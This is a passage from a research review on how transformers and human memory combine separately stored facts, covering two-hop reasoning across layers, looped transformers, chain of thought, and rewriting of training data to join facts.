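After training, the model did better than chance on pairs it had never seen, and it was more accurate when the two items were farther apart. Its internal activity was arranged largely by this distance.

A network can produce this result by giving each item a number and subtracting one number from the other to compare two items. If neighbours must differ by at least 1, the smallest numbers that work are 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. B is then 2 above D, although no training example compared them. Learning about B and C changes B's number, which the network uses again when it compares B with D. The sentence about Hay and the question about Russ had no such overlap.

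This is much closer to slowly built overlap than to revival. The network trained on about 1.8 million questions about only six neighbouring pairs, all mixed together. C-HORSE's short pathway, which links A with C through shared cells, also needs many mixed repetitions.

The network had not learned a general rule of transitive inference. Geerts and colleagues gave another network a new order in each prompt and trained it only on neighbouring items. It learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy the answer, and it failed on new pairs unless they included an item from the end of the list. Nothing in the training questions had shown that the relation was transitive, so success when the order is learned in the weights reflects a bias towards placing items on a simple scale.

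Language models may have a similar bias. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) taught models relations such as a < b and b < c by training only the representations of newly added tokens. The models mostly did better than chance at judging relations such as a < c, though not reliably on every question. The new representations had an orderly structure, and Shaki and colleagues concluded that the core of the reasoning happened during training.

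### The same ranking for people and models

Han and McClelland compared people with fine-tuned models directly in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025). The people and the models learned an invented ranking of the chess ability of Einstein, Elvis Presley and three American presidents. In training, they judged true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, and each pair of names always appeared in the same order. For example, they might learn that "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein" is true. The test included reversed statements, such as "Einstein is worse at chess than Lincoln", and comparisons between names that were not neighbours.

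Of the 72 volunteers, 54 learned the original statements well enough for the main analysis. The three models, with 67 to 70 billion parameters, learned them perfectly.

| Ranking | People, whole test | Fine-tuned models, whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein above Presley | 90% | 79% |
| Presley above Einstein | 86% | 73% |

The models scored at chance on reversed statements, even though they only had to judge them true or false rather than recall a name. They did better on comparisons between non-neighbours, especially the first and last in the ranking, which a model can compare without learning the full order.

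The models' weaker inferences don't necessarily contradict the results from the small transformer. Han and McClelland designed the statements so that every comparison between non-neighbours required reversing at least one of them, whereas the small transformer's training data could present each pair in either order. The reversal curse may therefore account for much of the gap between people and models.

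Of the 54 volunteers, 29 also reported keeping the full ranking in mind to a large degree while learning, which an ordinary training step does not do, and 37 reported doing so during the test. Volunteers who used a ranking were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the others. They took roughly the same time on every type of question, while the others took longer on reversed statements and on comparisons with one person in between.

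Volunteers gave these reports after the test, so they may have misremembered when they formed the ranking. If the reports are roughly right, many volunteers recalled earlier statements and reorganised them as they learned. One of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, answered almost perfectly when it had the finished ranking in its prompt and could reason in writing. It could use a ranking, but fine-tuning on separate statements had not given it one it could use reliably.

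The researchers fine-tuned the models by training a limited set of added weights on only a few sentences with fixed wording. More varied training might have narrowed the gap.

### From neighbours to distant connections

A model can also learn positions for items that don't form a single ranking. Noroozizadeh and colleagues distinguish two ways of storing links in weights. In a lookup table, each item has an arbitrary code, and a separate grid of weights records which items go together. In what they call geometric memory, the codes themselves carry the information, because training places connected items near each other. In their simplest forms, the scores for a link from u to v are:

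lookup score = code(u)ᵀ × W × code(v)

geometric score = code(u) · code(v)

Finding a distant connection in a lookup table means following one link after another, but in geometric memory, distant items on the same path can already have similar codes.

The researchers tested this with graphs of up to 50,000 points, arranged in paths that spread out from a centre. The model learned every link in both directions, as separate examples. For 75 per cent of the paths, it also practised naming the first point after the centre when given the last one. It was then tested on the remaining paths. With 10,000 paths, a random guess would be right 0.01 per cent of the time, but models reached up to 100 per cent accuracy.

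When the researchers kept the items' initial codes fixed during training, the model failed even after 50,000 epochs. This suggests that the model needed to move the codes closer together and had not simply learned to follow the links. The first and last points of a path also had similar codes in models that had learned only the individual links, so the practice questions were not the only cause of the similarity.

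In much smaller networks, a lookup table formed in two training steps, while the geometry took 100 to 200, which is another case of gradual overlap. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the geometry formed even when a lookup table was just as compact and easier to learn, and they cannot fully explain why. In simpler networks, they trace it to training's tendency to favour broad patterns of connection over purely local ones.

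Small transformers fail at a similar task when the graph is in the prompt, even if it is tiny. One likely reason is that each prompt contained a new graph, while the graph in the weights stayed the same throughout training, so the model had time to organise it. Larger language models, by contrast, combine facts about people and films better when the facts are in the prompt than when the models must recall them from their weights.

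On the large graphs, the model failed if it had learned the links only in the outward direction. This fits the reversal curse, but it doesn't show that training revives earlier links. In the test, the model is given the end of a path and has to answer a question about its beginning, so it could need backward links just to do that.

It is unclear how far geometric memory extends to ordinary language. Every link in the graph is of the same kind, but marriage and birthplace are different relations. Placing Russ near Showing wouldn't distinguish between those relations. Geometric memory might also create false associations between items that end up close together.

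### A fact that no document states

In the most striking case of joining during training, the model infers a fact from thousands of clues. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". One document might say that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the place, so that the model couldn't identify it from a close neighbour.

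City 50337 was Paris, though no document mentioned this. After training on about 5,000 examples for each city, the models named the hidden cities correctly 56 per cent of the time on average, without written reasoning.

Each example changes how the model responds to the name "City 50337". A single distance is consistent with many locations, but a representation that fits thousands of distances has to put the city roughly where Paris is. The model can then use what it has already learned about Paris. Evans describes this kind of learning as finding a way to compress the data.

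Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt, and the model essentially failed to identify the cities when it couldn't write out its reasoning. They argue that a model is therefore unlikely to recall the documents and work out the answer during the test. This is plausible, but reading 200 documents in a prompt is not equivalent to having thousands stored in the weights.

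The name may help by giving the model one representation to keep updating. In another task, the model saw inputs and outputs from two unnamed hidden functions. It identified the functions more often than the baseline but performed poorly overall. Still, names are not always necessary. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes models that chose risky options in training and could later describe themselves as risky.

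Inferring one hidden fact is easier than combining two new ones. After learning several named functions, the model could often define them, but it beat the baseline by only 6 per cent when asked to apply one function to the output of another. It beat the baseline by 20 per cent when asked to add or subtract functions. The model had practised such combinations with other functions.

The models could also work backwards from a function's output to its input, even though they were trained only on the forward direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the model learns a simple rule and can already invert such rules. No rule leads from Hay to Russ, so a model has to learn that link separately.

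### Learning to use facts already in the weights

Training can also teach a model how to draw conclusions from facts it has stored. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied this in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They taught OLMo-7b a new fact, such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and tested whether it could combine this with something it already knew, such as the language people speak in Tokyo. In a second set of tests, the model had to recall a known fact first and then apply the new one. After learning that John Doe was the mayor of Tokyo, it had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

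Training improved the model's answers to both kinds of question. But when Feng and colleagues kept some layers fixed during fine-tuning, the effects on the two kinds were very different. The table gives the average rank of the correct answer, where 0 means the model always put it first.

| Layers that could not change | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
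| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The model could still recall the new facts perfectly unless all its layers were frozen. So it can store the same fact in several places, but the fact helps it answer a question only if processing that question draws on the place where the fact is stored. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* similarly finds that a model can retrieve a fine-tuned fact while processing the name or just before giving the answer, and sometimes needs to do both.

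Feng and colleagues use the term "extractive structures" for the parts of the network that find and use a stored fact. They propose that these structures form when a model has already stored a fact and then trains on one of its consequences. The model can lower its loss by memorising the consequence or by learning to derive it from the stored fact.

To test this, they assigned an animal to each city and invented the relations "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal was the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Some models learned the dax facts first, some learned the implied wug facts first, and others learned them mixed together. All then learned dax facts about new people. The models that had learned the wug facts first were much worse at inferring the wug facts about these new people, although they had learned all the training statements.

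This case is the closest of these to revival, because an older fact seems to become active while the model learns something new, and affects what the training step changes. But the model learns a general way of using facts about cities, which doesn't require a joined record of two particular facts. The new text also stated the conclusion, which nobody did for Russ and Showing.

For further evidence, the researchers copied only the weight changes from the second stage of training, when the model learned the consequences, into a model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the conclusions that followed from those cities improved from 9.1 to 1.1. Copying the changes from a model that had learned the consequences without the facts improved it only to 8.4. Some of the original conclusions also carried over, so the original model had partly memorised them.

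The final test used new people but familiar cities. The model had already been trained to go from Tokyo to the tiger, so a new fact about Tokyo could use the same route. The models that learned about Russ had no such training with Hay.

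## What does it take to chain two stored facts in one forward pass?

To name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing out the intermediate step, a model has to identify the spouse, Hay, in its earlier layers and look up Hay's birthplace, Showing, in its later ones. The later layers need their own way to get from Hay to Showing, and it has to work from the internal pattern the earlier layers produced for Hay. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 suggest that a standard transformer learns to do this mainly for facts it has combined during training.

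Chaining two stored facts in one forward pass is the closest counterpart of retrieval-time inference. The REMERGE model of memory uses the same stored pairs on every pass, so it doesn't matter when Hay becomes active. But a standard transformer runs through its layers once, and each layer has different weights. If only layer 3 can supply Hay's birthplace, a model that doesn't recover Hay until layer 9 can't use that fact.

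### Finding the bridge item too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps inside six language models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used questions about real people and works, such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". For each model, they compared questions it answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it had both facts stored.

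To find out when the model retrieved John Lennon, the bridge between the two facts, researchers copied its internal activity at the word "Imagine" into another prompt that made the model describe what the activity represented. The bridge item appeared in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, mostly in activity from early layers. The final answer usually appeared later, at the last word of the question.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge item first appeared around layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly and around layer 12 when it didn't. It appeared in 46 per cent of cases either way, so the difference was in timing. But the gap was small in most of the other models, and in two of the six the item appeared slightly later when the model answered correctly.

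In a second, more direct test of the idea, Biran and colleagues took the activity from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same word, and let the model continue. This gave the model another chance to use the facts in its earlier layers. For between 32 and 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the word, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

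A 32-layer model offers almost 500 such choices, and a repair counted if any one of them worked, so some of the repairs may be luck. Nobody can yet predict which choice will work. Still, the result suggests that many of these models could connect the facts if they could use their earlier layers twice.

### How later layers acquire the second fact

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented items. They also trained it on two-hop questions built from 95 per cent of the facts (the practised facts). The other 5 per cent (the isolated facts) appeared in training only on their own.

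The model learned its training examples in about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2 per cent of new two-hop questions about practised facts, because it was mostly memorising answers. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right, a kind of late improvement researchers call grokking. On questions built from isolated facts, it still showed no sign of success after 2 million steps.

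In the trained model, the layers up to layer 5 found the bridge item, and the layers above it looked up the second fact. The upper layers had their own copy of every fact used as the second step of a training question.

Wang and colleagues explain the switch from memorising to chaining by how much the model has to store. In one of their set-ups, memorising means storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, or 313,600 items. Chaining needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training penalises large weights, which in the long run favours the method that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, the model switched sooner when there were more two-hop questions per fact, but not when there were simply more facts.

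The model fails with isolated facts for the same reason. Training never requires it to use them in its upper layers, so nothing pushes it to store them there.

The problem disappears if the model can look up both facts at once. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model on facts such as people's ages and asked it to compare two people. After long training, it succeeded even with isolated facts, because it looked up both ages in its lower layers and compared them in its upper ones. This may be why larger language models are better at adding up several remembered numbers than at following a chain of facts.

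### Which fact needs the practice?

Wang and colleagues tested questions in which both facts were practised or both were isolated. Ye, Yao and colleagues added the two mixed cases in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025). Zhang, Wang and colleagues then used all four cases to work out what goes wrong in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). The 2026 study's eight-layer model learned 38,000 practised facts, 2,000 isolated facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. The last column of the table gives results for a looped version of that model, which uses the same layers twice.

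| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | About 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% | 84% |

Whether the standard model could chain two facts depended almost entirely on the second fact. The model had stored the isolated facts and could use them as the first step of a chain, but not as the second.

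To use a fact in a given step, the model must have practiced using that fact in that step. Ye and colleagues removed some facts from the second step of every training question but left them in the first. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step, while its other answers were unaffected. The more often a fact had appeared in the second step during training, the sooner the model learned to use it there.

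This pattern matches two of the results that puzzled Balesni and colleagues. The chain from Russ through Hay to Showing belongs in the bottom row of the table. The question about the creator of Nadia's favourite language probably belongs in the second row, since Scala had probably appeared as a bridge item in Llama's earlier training.

### Knowing the fact in the wrong form

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the bridge item itself was the problem. They replaced the pattern that represented it at layer 5 of a two-hop question with a pattern for the same item from a different fact. In our example, they would replace the "Hay" that the model recovered from "Russ's spouse" with the "Hay" it recovered from "the owner of the bakery".

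Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong, so the model had no consistent pattern for each item. Swaps from practised facts began to work later, at about the time the model learned to answer new questions that combined practised facts. Swaps from isolated facts began to work later still, as the model learned to answer questions that started from an isolated fact. By then the model had the same pattern for Hay, whichever fact led to it. The failures must therefore come from what the model does after forming that pattern.

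When the model is asked directly where Hay was born, its lower layers can get from the name to the city. The upper layers then only have to pass that city, "Showing", to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers are needed to identify Hay, so the upper layers have to find the city. Learning the birthplace as a single fact did not train the upper layers to do this.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this account. They tried to predict the model's final activity from its activity at layer 5 with a simple linear formula. The formula worked almost perfectly for single facts, as it should if the upper layers only pass on an answer, but much less well for two-hop questions.

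They also blocked the flow of information to the last word of the question from the word before it, three layers at a time. Blocking it in layers 6 to 8 made little difference to accuracy on single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. Blocking it in the lower layers reduced accuracy on single facts and barely affected two-hop questions.

A model can take the first step and reach the bridge item, "Hay", even if its later layers can't take the next one, so it's easy to miss this failure by checking only for the bridge item. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge item from their model's internal activity in 92 per cent of cases involving practised facts before the model could answer any new two-hop questions.

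The form of the fact may also explain why forcing the facts into layers in the right order didn't help Balesni and colleagues' model. Its later layers learned Hay's birthplace from sentences that named Hay, so they may not have been able to use the pattern the model recovers from Russ.

Zhang and colleagues tested their diagnosis by further training the upper layers on the isolated facts, using the model's internal patterns for the items as input instead of the words. The model was trained on no two-hop questions about these facts, yet it became much better at the two kinds of question it had been failing. This is strong evidence that the upper layers had lacked a usable copy of the second fact.

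### Longer chains

Each extra fact in a chain needs another lookup in a later layer. Yao and colleagues trained a small transformer on chains of up to four relations, such as the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer. When they altered the model's internal activity, they found that the first bridge item (Jennifer's teacher in this example) mattered most in layer 1, the next in layers 2 and 3, and the others in later layers.

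The larger of the two datasets had 500 names and 20 relations. The table shows the smallest tested number of training questions at which the model answered more than 80 per cent of new questions correctly.

| Facts in the chain | Possible sequences of relations | Questions needed | Questions needed after practice on shorter chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 8,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
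| 4 | 160,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The growth seems to come from the number of possible sequences rather than the number of facts to combine. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned chains of four facts from just 20,000 questions. Teaching short chains first also helped, because the model could build each new lookup on those it had already learned. Mixing short and long chains from the start helped much less.

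Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the length of the chain, at least for some sets of relations. For a chain of k facts, with numbers stored to p bits, d units per layer and H attention heads, their bound is:

number of layers ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

The proof assumes that the words the model attends to don't depend on the person the question starts from. The bound is also very loose. With 32-bit numbers, 768 units and 12 heads, typical of a small model, it would require a second layer only for chains of more than about 2.4 million facts. The trained model did its lookups one after another, which is better evidence that real models need more layers for longer chains.

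### Using the same layers twice

If the difficulty is that later layers lack the facts stored in earlier ones, the obvious remedy is to give them the same weights. Looped transformers (also called recurrent-depth transformers) do this by running the same layers repeatedly, so the facts stored in those layers are available in every loop.

Zhang and colleagues made layers 5 to 8 of their model share weights with layers 1 to 4. This produced the looped results in the table of four question types, with no new training questions. An appendix gives lower scores for a looped model, about 80 per cent on questions that start from an isolated fact and 60 per cent when both facts are isolated. Both scores are still far above the standard model's score on questions with two isolated facts. A looped model with only four layers scored about 10 per cent on those questions.

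Looping also helped with real facts from Wikidata, where accuracy was 66 per cent when both facts were isolated. But the researchers chose an unusually dense set of facts so that they could train on 7.2 two-hop questions per fact. They cite an ordinary multi-hop dataset that has about 0.5 questions per fact, which is too few for this kind of learning.

Sharing weights also changed how the model represented the bridge item. In the looped model, the item's pattern at layer 5 closely resembled the pattern its name produces at layer 1, with a similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. In the standard model, the similarity was about zero. The looped model could therefore process a recalled Hay much like the word "Hay" in a prompt.

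In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues found the same contrast with facts arranged in the same way. Neither a four-layer model run once nor a standard eight-layer model ever learned to combine isolated facts. A model that ran its four layers twice learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and one that ran them four times needed about 2,000.

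Looped models can also follow chains longer than any they have practised. One model trained with eight loops on chains of up to 12 facts could handle chains of 19 when Kohli and colleagues let it loop more times at test time. In a separate experiment that began with short chains, an eight-loop model learned to combine 16 facts from no more than 15,000 questions of each length. The steep growth in Yao and colleagues' data is therefore not inevitable, although the two studies used different sets of facts.

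The looped models' confidence in the correct answer rose to a peak and then fell with additional loops, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. Varying the number of loops during training slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

### Why looping may not be enough for Russ

The isolated facts in these experiments were about familiar items. Each item was the starting point of about 20 facts, most of which were practised, so the item had usually been a bridge in other training questions. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, no other training question used Hay as a bridge.

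In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test that is closer to the case of Russ and Hay. They invented two groups of 500 items, with no facts connecting the groups. The model learned all the facts in both, but practised two-hop questions about only one group.

| Model | New questions about the practised group | Questions about the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Below 20% | About 0% |
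| Ordinary looped transformer | 71.1% | 8.3% |
| DiscoLoop | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

After its first loop, the ordinary looped model gave the correct bridge item a probability of almost 1, even in the unpractised group. The model had also learned the second fact, and its second loop used the weights that stored it. But the pattern passed from the first loop to the second only weakly resembled the one for the bridge item's name, with a similarity of 0.33 in the practised group and 0.27 in the unpractised group. In Zhang and colleagues' more successful looped model, the comparable figure was 0.68.

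Fu and colleagues then changed the pattern without any further training. Between the loops, they mixed in the standard pattern for the name of the item that the model rated most likely. An even mixture raised accuracy to nearly 100 per cent in both groups. The model had already found the right bridge item and stored the right fact, but its pattern for the item was too unlike an ordinary input for the second loop to use reliably.

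DiscoLoop builds this correction into the model. Between loops, it adds a blend of the patterns for all possible words, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. It also reached about 95 per cent on the unpractised group when the facts were English sentences instead of symbols. The gain was much smaller in ordinary language modelling, where a 440-million-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks rose from 49.3 to 50.5. The large advantage may therefore be specific to problems that require chaining facts.

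*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) points out that a looped model, which reuses its layers, has less room to store facts than an equally deep standard model because it has fewer separate weights. Looping helps a model use its stored facts but doesn't increase how many it can store for its size.

### Writing the bridge item down

A written chain of thought solves both problems because "Hay" goes back to the first layer as an ordinary word. The model can then use the fact about Hay's birthplace in the form it learned, and it needs only one usable copy of each fact.

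*Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) found this reuse in models trained to write the bridge item before the answer. Even a two-layer model could learn to do it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training raised accuracy on questions with two isolated facts to nearly 100 per cent, higher than their own looped model achieved.

The loop through text still depends on what the model has learned to write. Models trained on the written steps for two facts could not directly answer questions that needed three. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports a similar limitation. Models that wrote their steps coped reliably when some elements were left out of the two-hop training examples, but always failed when others were. For the remaining elements, results varied between training runs.

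A model can get much of the benefit without adding the steps to its context. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to produce short thoughts in words while reading a question. The system took these thoughts from a late layer, turned them into patterns and fed them into an early layer along with the next words of the question. On one set of two-hop questions, the models scored 54.9 per cent with this method, 54.8 with an ordinary chain of thought and 33.5 when answering directly.

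Another method in the same comparison, which feeds back internal patterns that don't correspond to words, scored only 33.7 per cent. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that the form of the recalled item matters, but the methods also differ in how models learn to use them.

### Where the comparison with REMERGE breaks down

Looping and writing both restore something like REMERGE's cycle, in which a recalled item becomes the next cue to the same memories. DiscoLoop comes closest because it feeds the bridge item back in nearly the form it would have as an input. Big-loop recurrence in the brain may work similarly, by returning recalled items to the layers where new input arrives.

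However, REMERGE needs no practice at chaining. Once its pairs are strong enough, activity spreads from one to the next. People can make such inferences after seeing each pair a few times, while the looped transformers needed thousands of passes through thousands of two-hop questions. This may be partly because their task was harder. They had to learn to apply two named relations in the right order, which REMERGE can't represent.

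In the worked example with Russ, each further pass made REMERGE favour Showing more strongly over the other city, whereas a looped transformer can lose a correct answer if it keeps looping. REMERGE can also keep several candidates partly active, while a written chain of thought commits the model to one name. If the model writes the wrong spouse, the next lookup starts from the wrong person.

The evidence is also stronger for transformers than for the brain. Researchers have altered particular layers of transformers and shown that a fact can be usable at one layer but not at another. REMERGE's single store is an assumption, and the brain scans that support its loop can't rule out that people had already joined the memories. The transformer results show what a system without reuse has to learn, but they don't show that the brain avoids the problem the way REMERGE proposes.

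## Do rewritten training data and external memory help models combine facts?

Models combine separate facts better when someone rewrites the training text to connect them, or when a search system puts the relevant documents into the context with the question. Rewriting resembles the brain's replay of memories during rest and sleep, because it can join facts after they are recorded and before anyone needs them together. Search resembles episodic memory, the brain's store of particular experiences. Both methods need a way to identify which facts belong together, and ordinary training doesn't provide one.

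### Learning something before it is useful

Rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty will walk past food and water in a maze. When they are put back hungry, they head straight for the food. Psychologists call this latent learning, learning something that doesn't matter for the current task but may help with a later one.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that language models are bad at learning information that their current task doesn't require but a later one might. They count the reversal curse as an example, since training on "Plato taught Aristotle" never requires a model to say who taught Aristotle.

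To study this, they trained transformers from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each matching 40 input symbols with output symbols. For some codebooks, the training text listed every match but never used certain ones to encode a message. The model could recite these matches and could encode with them if the codebook was in its context, but it almost always failed when it had to encode from memory. Models also failed to reverse facts they had learned in one direction. In mazes, they were worse at reaching objects they had often passed but never had to find.

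The researchers then added a stand-in for a perfect memory, which they call an oracle. During both training and testing, it put several earlier examples into the context, at least one of which contained the information the model needed. With this help, the model did well on the unused code matches and the reversed facts. In the mazes, it reached the unpractised objects much more often, though still less often than the practised ones. The benefit was small on the questions about invented categories, a set that included two-step inferences.

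Retrieval helped only if the model had learned in training to use its context. In the reversal task, an eighth of the training examples stated a fact and its reverse together. Without such examples, the model with the oracle got only about 12 per cent of the reversals right, and about 6 per cent in the equivalent codebook test. This fits Allen-Zhu's finding that small base models often can't link two facts even when both are in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that a lack of such examples also explains why retrieval helped only a little with the invented categories.

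Two control experiments ruled out simpler explanations. Putting irrelevant examples into the context didn't help with reversals, and neither did training on larger batches without retrieval.

### What a real memory would have to do

The oracle selects from examples that the researchers already know are relevant. A real memory has to find relevant examples among everything it has stored, using only the current question. Relevance can also be hard to define. In one version of the maze task, the researchers had to limit the oracle to journeys through the same maze that involved the target object and started near the model's current position.

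Two-hop questions are even harder. Reversing a fact takes one old document, but answering a question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse takes two, and the document about Hay's birthplace doesn't mention Russ. A search system would have to find the document about the marriage, get the name "Hay" from it and search again, much as REMERGE feeds a recalled item back in as a cue. The oracle guaranteed only one relevant example, so its best results show that retrieval can make a single stored fact usable in a new way, but are weaker evidence that it helps models combine facts.

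### How many paraphrases does a fact need?

Rephrasing a sentence in training helps a model use the information much more than repeating it does. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", and tested whether the models could then behave like each chatbot. With 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 succeeded at most 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent before training. With 300 paraphrases, it succeeded 17 per cent of the time.

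In a harder version, separate documents said that a company called Latent AI made Pangolin. The prompt mentioned only the company, so the model had to combine two documents to answer in German. The best model averaged 9 per cent across the seven chatbots, although GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time with one prompt. The researchers later said that this required at least ten paraphrases of every fact, and that they didn't know why paraphrases helped.

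One plausible reason is that varied wording links the fact to more patterns of activity inside the model, so a later question is more likely to produce activity that overlaps with one of them. Some paraphrases also reverse the order of the names.

However, paraphrasing does not reliably help models combine facts. Balesni and colleagues phrased each question in 30 ways, but their models still couldn't connect Russ with Showing. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that loose associations may have been enough to pass the Pangolin test.

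Estimates of how much rewriting is enough vary even for single facts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which five variations were enough, but uses 200 to 300 short documents for each invented entity to make the training more realistic. In *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on five rewritten versions of each passage correctly answered 58 per cent of questions about the passages, and one trained on 27 answered 71 per cent.

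### Writing the conclusion into the training data

No paraphrase of "Hay was born in Showing" will mention Russ, so new text can supply the missing conclusion only if it draws on both facts.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write such text. In their "local" method, the model rephrased or reversed one sentence at a time. In their "global" method, it had the whole training set in its context and wrote out what could be inferred from one document together with the others. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original data plus the generated text.

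In one test, models learned from text that linked invented celebrities and their descriptions in one order, then had to match them in the reverse order. Models scored close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning. Putting all the original documents in the prompt gave almost perfect scores, and fine-tuning with the added text did nearly as well.

Another test used 2,200 short documents about categories with nonsense names. For instance, the model had to conclude that gruds are rony from "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony". The added text improved these inferences too, and fine-tuning with it often worked better than putting documents in the prompt. The global method generally did best, but not by much. Questions about a category remained difficult when the original documents gave only its parent category.

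The added text can state the conclusion being tested. This makes the method useful, but it also means that a model may answer correctly without combining facts during the test. For example, if a document states that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, the model needs only that one fact to answer the two-hop question.

Splitting the rewritten documents into separate sentences for training also improved the results. If a fact appears twice in one document, the model can predict the second statement by copying from the first, so training is less likely to store the fact in the weights. Prato and colleagues' models may have had this problem when the same two articles always appeared together.

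### Connections within one document

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used rewriting to teach a model the contents of 265 articles and short books. Their method, EntiGraph, first lists the important people, places and ideas in a document. A language model then writes about how each pair or group of three is related in that document. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million.

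After training on EntiGraph text, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.2 per cent of four-choice questions without seeing the documents, up from 39.5 per cent. Training on the original documents alone slightly lowered its score. Paraphrases helped less than EntiGraph text, and adding more of them brought smaller gains.

Yang and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple mathematical model in which training only memorises relations that the text states. If the documents link A with B and B with C, the trained model knows those two links but not the one between A and C. Rewriting adds a link between two items whenever a path connects them. For a large collection in which each item has λ stated links to others on average, the share of pairs that rewriting can eventually link is about:

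share of pairs = (1 − ρ)²

Here ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)), and is the chance that the paths leading from an item soon run out. With 1,000 items and two links from each, the documents state only 0.2 per cent of the possible links, but ρ is about 0.20, so rewriting could eventually supply about 63 per cent of them. With 1.5 links from each item, it could supply only about 34 per cent.

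The calculation assumes that the rewriting model can follow every path and that every path leads to something worth knowing. EntiGraph looks for connections only within a single document, so it would never connect Russ and Showing if they appeared in different documents. The test also let the model write out its reasoning before answering, so the improvement doesn't show that the model combined facts without written reasoning.

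### Connections between documents

In *WRAP++*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further by pairing Wikipedia articles that link to each other. A language model wrote questions that needed both articles, with answers that explained how the facts fitted together. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8 billion tokens of either this text or one of several alternatives.

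| Additional training text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Linked articles placed together, with no new text | 35.4% |
| Questions and answers about linked articles, preceded by the articles | 38.9% |
| Questions and answers about single articles | 42.6% |
| Questions and answers about random pairs of articles | 43.5% |
| Questions and answers about linked pairs of articles | 45.1% |

Placing related articles together barely helped, so the model benefited from text that spelled out the connections. Including the articles before the questions lowered the score, probably because the model could copy the answers from them. When given random pairs of articles, the writing model invented connections.

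Linked pairs beat single articles by 2.5 percentage points, and about two-thirds of that advantage disappeared when the pairs were random. The test, SimpleQA, consists mostly of questions about single facts, and a question counts as correct if any of 128 attempts is right. The experiment therefore shows that connecting text makes facts easier to recover, but it doesn't test whether the model can combine facts that the text didn't connect.

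Training a model on rewrites of single documents can also help it answer questions that draw on several. SPA rewrites source texts with seven fixed prompts and has no separate step for finding links between documents. Tang and colleagues found that it still beat EntiGraph on multi-document questions about a collection of 609 articles, when the model answered without the articles in its prompt. Better memory for the individual facts may be part of the reason, as it was for the students in Bauer's laboratory. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to connecting facts may therefore come from learning each fact more thoroughly.

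### Joining facts in an index

A system can also combine facts without changing the model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages related to a question and puts them into the model's context. *IndexRAG* (Bao and Shi, 2026) adds sentences to the searchable index, each combining facts from different documents.

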